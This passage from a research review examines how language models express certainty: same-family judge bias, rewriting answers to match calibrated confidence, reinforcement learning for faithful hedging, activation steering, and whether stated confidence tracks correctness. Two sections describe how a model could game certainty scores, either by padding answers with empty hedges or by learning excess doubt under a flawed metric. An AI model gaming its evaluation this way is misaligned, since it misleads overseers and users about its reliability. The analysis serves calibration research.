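The bias is harder to notice when the receiver is also a language model, particularly one from the same family as the judge. Yona and colleagues ask the judge "how likely you think this assertion is to be true", based only on the answer. A researcher studying acceptance might then ask the receiver whether the same assertion is true. If the judge and the receiver are the same model, it has been asked nearly the same question twice, and its two replies may agree however the assertion is worded.

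Models from one family may also share reactions that people don't have. Suppose a judge and a receiver from the same family both treat "to the best of my knowledge" as a serious warning, while people treat it as a formality. The judge's score would predict the receiver's behaviour very well, which might be enough for a developer who only wants a forecast. But the score would not measure how certain the text sounds to a person, and a judge from another family might predict the receiver's behaviour much less accurately.

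Researchers have often used some of the models they study as judges too, though mainly to measure how models express certainty, not how receivers respond to it. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra as a judge and also evaluated it. All three judges in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* were among the five models whose answers they scored.

Llama 4 Maverick showed no obvious sign of favouring its own answers in the study by Tao and colleagues. The average gap between its certainty scores and the answers' accuracy was 0.12 for its own answers. For five other models with similar accuracy, the gap ranged from 0.10 for Grok 3 to 0.17 for GPT-4.1. This is only a rough check, because the models may really have differed in how well their wording matched their accuracy.

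Researchers studying compliance could test for this problem by scoring every text with judges from at least two model families, then checking whether each judge predicts compliance better for models in its own family than for other models. They would also need human ratings for some of the texts. If scores from a judge in the same family as the model being tested predicted compliance much better than the human ratings did, the difference would probably come from something other than how certain the text sounds to people.

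## What happens when a certainty score is used to steer or evaluate a model?

Using a certainty score to change a model's wording usually improves the score. The new wording is not always a better guide to which answers are right, and there is very little evidence about whether people or other models act on it differently.

Developers can change how certain a model sounds by prompting it to hedge, having another model rewrite its answers, training it to express doubt differently, or altering its internal activations while it writes. They also have to decide what the certainty should match, such as how often the answers are right or how consistently the model gives them.

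### Rewriting finished answers

The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* rewrites answers so that they sound about as certain as they are likely to be right:

1. The model answers a question 20 times. Another model groups the answers by meaning, and the researchers keep one from the largest group.
2. The researchers estimate the model's confidence in that answer from its wording, from its token probabilities, or from the share of the 20 answers in the largest group.
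3. A formula adjusts the estimate. The researchers fit it beforehand to answers they know to be right or wrong.
4. A program finds the five expressions on a scored list that best match the adjusted estimate.
5. An editing model rewrites the answer, using those expressions as a guide.

The formula in step 3 is:

adjusted confidence = σ(w × log(c / (1 − c)) + b)

Here c is the original estimate, and σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The fitted number b raises or lowers the confidence in all the answers, and w scales the differences between them. If w is 0, every answer gets the same confidence.

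The researchers tested five models and compared the rewritten answers with answers from models they had simply told to hedge when unsure. Each cell of the table gives two numbers, both averaged over the five models. The first is the calibration error, the average gap between how certain answers sound and how often they are right (lower is better). The second is how often a right answer sounds surer than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

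| Wording | Exam questions | Reading comprehension | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.206 / 0.513 | 0.316 / 0.498 | 0.369 / 0.610 |
| Prompted to hedge | 0.180 / 0.565 | 0.311 / 0.521 | 0.347 / 0.627 |
| Rewritten to match adjusted wording score | 0.128 / 0.533 | 0.179 / 0.488 | 0.223 / 0.600 |
| Rewritten to match adjusted agreement score | 0.104 / 0.636 | 0.131 / 0.588 | 0.203 / 0.664 |

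Rewriting reduced the calibration error far more than prompting did. But when the rewriting relied on the original wording (third row), it was worse than prompting at making right answers sound surer than wrong ones. On reading comprehension, it cut the calibration error by 43% but left the wording no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Hedging every answer equally, as a model does when it begins every reply with "probably", is enough to remove the average gap between certainty and accuracy. The original reading comprehension answers sounded 84% certain on average, and 56% of them were right, so making every answer sound 56% certain would close that gap. The formula tends toward this result when its input estimate is unrelated to correctness, because the best fit then has a w close to 0.

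Basing the hedges on agreement among the 20 answers made the wording more informative on all three sets, by 0.05 to 0.12. The improvement came from new information about the answer, which the hedges conveyed. This method requires the model to answer each question many times, which takes a lot of compute.

### The same judges at both ends

The adjustment targets correctness, but three judge models score how confident the rewritten answers sound. The same judges also score the listed expressions and the original answers. Their scores for the rewrites correlate with the intended confidence at more than 0.9, partly because the editing model received expressions that these judges had already scored.

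The researchers also gave the editing model the intended confidence as a mathematical distribution, without the list, and the judges' scores then matched the target less closely. The editing model may have chosen worse hedges, or it may have chosen hedges that people would understand but that the judges score differently. The study didn't test the hedges on readers, so it can't show which explanation is right, or whether people would accept fewer wrong answers after the rewriting.

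Rewriting can also change the content. A separate model compared each rewrite with the original and gave half marks when the two neither implied nor contradicted each other. Half marks are reasonable for a hedge, since "It might have opened in 1932" doesn't imply that it did. But a rewrite that replaced one detail with an unrelated one could also get half marks.

### A score that favours too much doubt

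The researchers introduced a second measure, Faithfulness Divergence, for how surprised readers should be when they learn whether an answer was right:

Faithfulness Divergence = n × KL(updated belief, original belief)

The original belief is a distribution of how certain the answer sounds to different readers. The updated belief is that distribution after adding one observation of whether the answer was right. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the difference between the two, and n is larger when readers agree about how certain the answer sounds. Wrong answers that sound certain to every reader get the worst scores.

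This is a useful way to find misleading answers, but it would be a poor training target. When readers agree closely, the formula is approximately:

- (1 − m) / (2m) for a right answer
- m / (2(1 − m)) for a wrong answer

Here m is how certain the answer sounds. Suppose that 9 of 10 answers are right. If they all sound 90% certain, which matches their accuracy, the average divergence is 0.50. If they all sound 75% certain, the average divergence falls to 0.30. A lower divergence counts as better, so a model trained only on this score would learn to sound less certain than it should.

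The researchers' method doesn't minimise the divergence, and they warn against using it as a training objective. But they report reductions in it as evidence of success, and a reduction could come partly from adding more doubt than is justified.

### Training a model to report its doubt

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to match their internal confidence instead of their accuracy. Their method works as follows:

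1. The model learns to write a confidence score after each sentence.
2. It answers each training question 32 times. Agreement among the answers provides an estimate of its internal confidence in each sentence.
3. It earns a reward when its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. It also earns rewards for correct answers, for confidence that matches correctness, and for using the right format.
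4. The model predicts how well its scores match its internal confidence. Among answers with an above-average match, those with accurate predictions have more influence on the training.
5. After training, a second model replaces the scores with suitable hedges.

In step 4, the training signal for a good match is multiplied by:

2 − (predicted match − actual match)²

The match is the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of the internal confidence. If three of an answer's four sentences are that close, the match is 0.75. A model that predicts 0.75 has its signal doubled, and one that predicts 0.25 still has it multiplied by 1.75. Because even poor predictions get a large multiplier, some of the method's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning could come from giving more weight to matching. A run that always doubled the signal would separate this effect from that of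 better self-prediction.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, averaged over ten sets of questions. A match of 1 would mean that expressed confidence always equalled internal confidence. Liu and colleagues calculate the match with their own revised version of an earlier measure.

| Version | Llama: match | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: match | Qwen: accuracy |
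|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With self-prediction, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With self-prediction, as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve a model's match on familiar questions while worsening it on others. After this training, Qwen's match score was 0.75 on the kind of trivia it had trained on, but only 0.20 on a test of hallucinations, where the original model had scored 0.54. With self-prediction, Qwen scored 0.82 on the hallucination test.

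A model can have a good match and still answer most questions wrong. When Liu and colleagues chose Qwen's training questions at random instead of using the model's own judgements, Qwen's match still rose from 0.54 to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. Someone who looked only at the match would have considered this a success. GPT-5 had a match of 0.61, well below the trained models, but it answered 69% of the questions correctly.

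Internal confidence can also be a poor guide to correctness. Liu and colleagues report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's internal confidence and whether its answer was right (1) or wrong (0), so lower is better. Llama scored 0.26 after the full training. A model with 41% accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 41% would score about 0.24. So Llama's hedges accurately reflected its internal confidence, but by this measure that confidence was slightly worse than always stating the average accuracy. Qwen did better, scoring 0.19 against about 0.25 for always stating its own average accuracy.

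Training could also improve the match between stated and internal confidence by changing the internal confidence instead of how the model reports it. A model that always gave the same answer and claimed 100% confidence would match perfectly, even when it was wrong. Rewarding correct answers discourages this, and Liu and colleagues found that their trained models also matched well on trivia questions where internal confidence was low, so this doesn't seem to have happened.

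### Changing a model's activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing each word. Steering adds some multiple of the average difference between certain and uncertain texts while the model writes, much as Fein and colleagues subtracted such a difference in reward models:

new activations = old activations + k × (certain average − uncertain average)

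If certainty is a single direction in the activations, a positive k should make the model sound more certain and a negative k less certain. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies steering to hedging. Liu and colleagues point out that this approach works only on models whose weights are available. It also relies on predefined probes, tools that read a property from the activations, which makes it harder to extend to new settings.

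The direction may contain more than certainty. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) examined the internals of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained to predict human ratings of assertiveness. They used 645 texts from the collection by Ghafouri and colleagues.

Tsujimura and Tagade found that the most assertive texts fell into two groups, which they labelled "emotional" and "logical" with the help of ChatGPT summaries. They had expected separate components for certainty and persuasion. Removing the emotional direction from the activations worsened the model's predictions for many kinds of text, while removing the logical direction mainly affected the logical texts. Expressions of certainty partly overlapped with the logical group but had little influence on the predicted ratings.

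If larger models are similar, a developer who reduces assertiveness could make a text calmer without making it sound less certain about the facts. But the evidence for the two components is weak, because only 25 of the texts counted as highly assertive and Tsujimura and Tagade identified the groups by eye on a two-dimensional map. The model's predictions were also poor, with a mean squared error of 1.94 on new texts. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1 if the ratings were standardised, as the researchers say they were.

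The experiment used human ratings of assertiveness as both the training target and the test of success. It measured changes in the predicted ratings, not in the model's writing, so it can't show whether removing either direction would change a reader's response.

### What a model's own hedges reveal

Steering would be less necessary if models already used hedges consistently, even if unusually. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident would mislead most people, but someone who knew its habits could correct for them. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests whether models are this consistent, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, Liu and Cohan averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it.

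These averages predicted the model's internal confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, where Liu and Cohan measured an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other sets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The same hedge can therefore go with different levels of confidence on different tasks.

The averages for different hedges were also close together. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, their standard deviation within a set was only 8% of their mean. This makes the small within-set errors less impressive, because if a model is highly confident in nearly all its answers, its confidence is easy to predict whichever hedge it uses. Liu and Cohan note that internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1, but most answers could still have been near the top of that range.

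Models tended to rank their hedges similarly across tasks, but much of this consistency came from treating the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. Excluding that marker lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed the correlation in Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, whether a model hedges seems to be a more dependable signal than which hedge it uses. A measure that scores "probably" above "possibly" may therefore add little when the model chose the word itself.

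### Confidence as willingness to answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a different weakness in models' stated confidence. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It did not know that it would later see its answer again and have to choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know".

Kumaran measured how well confidence separated answers the model kept from those it withheld, and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. For both, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the two shows which one confidence follows more closely:

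gap = separation of kept from withheld − separation of right from wrong

In tests of four models on two question sets, the median gap was 0.13 when models chose a confidence label, 0.20 when they gave a number, and 0.02 for token probabilities. Token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the labels did (0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65). Kumaran found the same pattern for stated confidence in four reasoning models.

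Stated confidence may measure only correctness even if it predicts a model's decision to answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 70%, its confidence would predict that decision perfectly, however badly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decision but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Random variation that affected both the rating and the decision could produce the same result. Either way, part of the stated confidence indicates how likely the model is to give the answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

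If developers trained a model to match its hedges to its stated confidence, the hedges could mostly repeat what users can already infer from the fact that it answered. Kumaran didn't test hedges, so hedges may follow correctness more or less closely than the confidence ratings do.

He also steered one model, Gemma 4, along a direction related to its stated confidence, which changed how it chose between answering and abstaining. This experiment tested only the steered model's own behaviour, so it doesn't show how a receiver would respond to the model's answers.

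### Hedges that express no particular doubt

A model can also learn to sound thoughtful without telling the reader what is uncertain. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, distinguishes hedging that points to evidence or limits a claim from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but does neither. "Some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory" limits a specific claim, but "These are deeply complex questions" doesn't identify a claim to doubt.

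Bakhshi compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people, half of them experts. Performed hesitancy was twice as common in the models' essays. But he had told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, and the human authors had no such instructions, so the prompt could explain some or all of the difference.

His distinction still shows how a model can game a certainty score. If the score counts any cautious remark as doubt, the model can add such remarks to every answer. Training can also make a model repeat a few hedges, because measures of how well hedges match internal confidence don't penalise repetition. Liu and colleagues give this repetition as one reason for training with numbers and leaving the choice of words to a separate model.

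In a comparison of two methods, the earlier one, which trains models directly on hedged sentences, kept repeating the same phrases and sentence structures. Readers may learn to ignore a hedge that they see in every answer, although the comparison didn't test that.

### Do the improvements hold up on new questions?

Trained models also express certainty that matches their internal confidence on questions they haven't seen, which is the best reply to these concerns. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on one set of trivia questions, then tested them on ten sets, including mathematics and science. The average match was at least 0.80 whether they trained on trivia, mathematics, hallucination detection or questions that may have no answer. The models are therefore unlikely to have just memorised which trivia answers to doubt.

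The format training in step 1 used 200 questions from each test set, so the test sets were not entirely new to the models. This can't explain the whole improvement, because the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had the same preparation, and Qwen's match was still much lower with that training.

A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues used the same measure of internal confidence, agreement among answers, in both training and testing. If agreement misses some of a model's uncertainty, testing on new questions won't reveal this. Testing the trained models against a measure not used in training, such as token probabilities, would be more informative.

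The rewriting method also transferred to new material. When the researchers fitted its formula to exam questions and used agreement as the signal, it reduced calibration error by 31% on reading comprehension and 34% on misconceptions. But the original answers sounded too certain on all three sets, so any adjustment that made them less certain would have helped to some extent. The reductions are therefore better evidence that the models hedged too little than that the method put hedges in the right places.

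People preferred the hedged answers from Liu and colleagues' method to the earlier method's answers 95% to 98% of the time on each of four qualities: variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability for the context. These ratings don't measure whether people accept the answers, and a reader can find a hedge natural and helpful and still accept the wrong answer that follows it. The closest evidence on acceptance is still the reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues, in which matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate.
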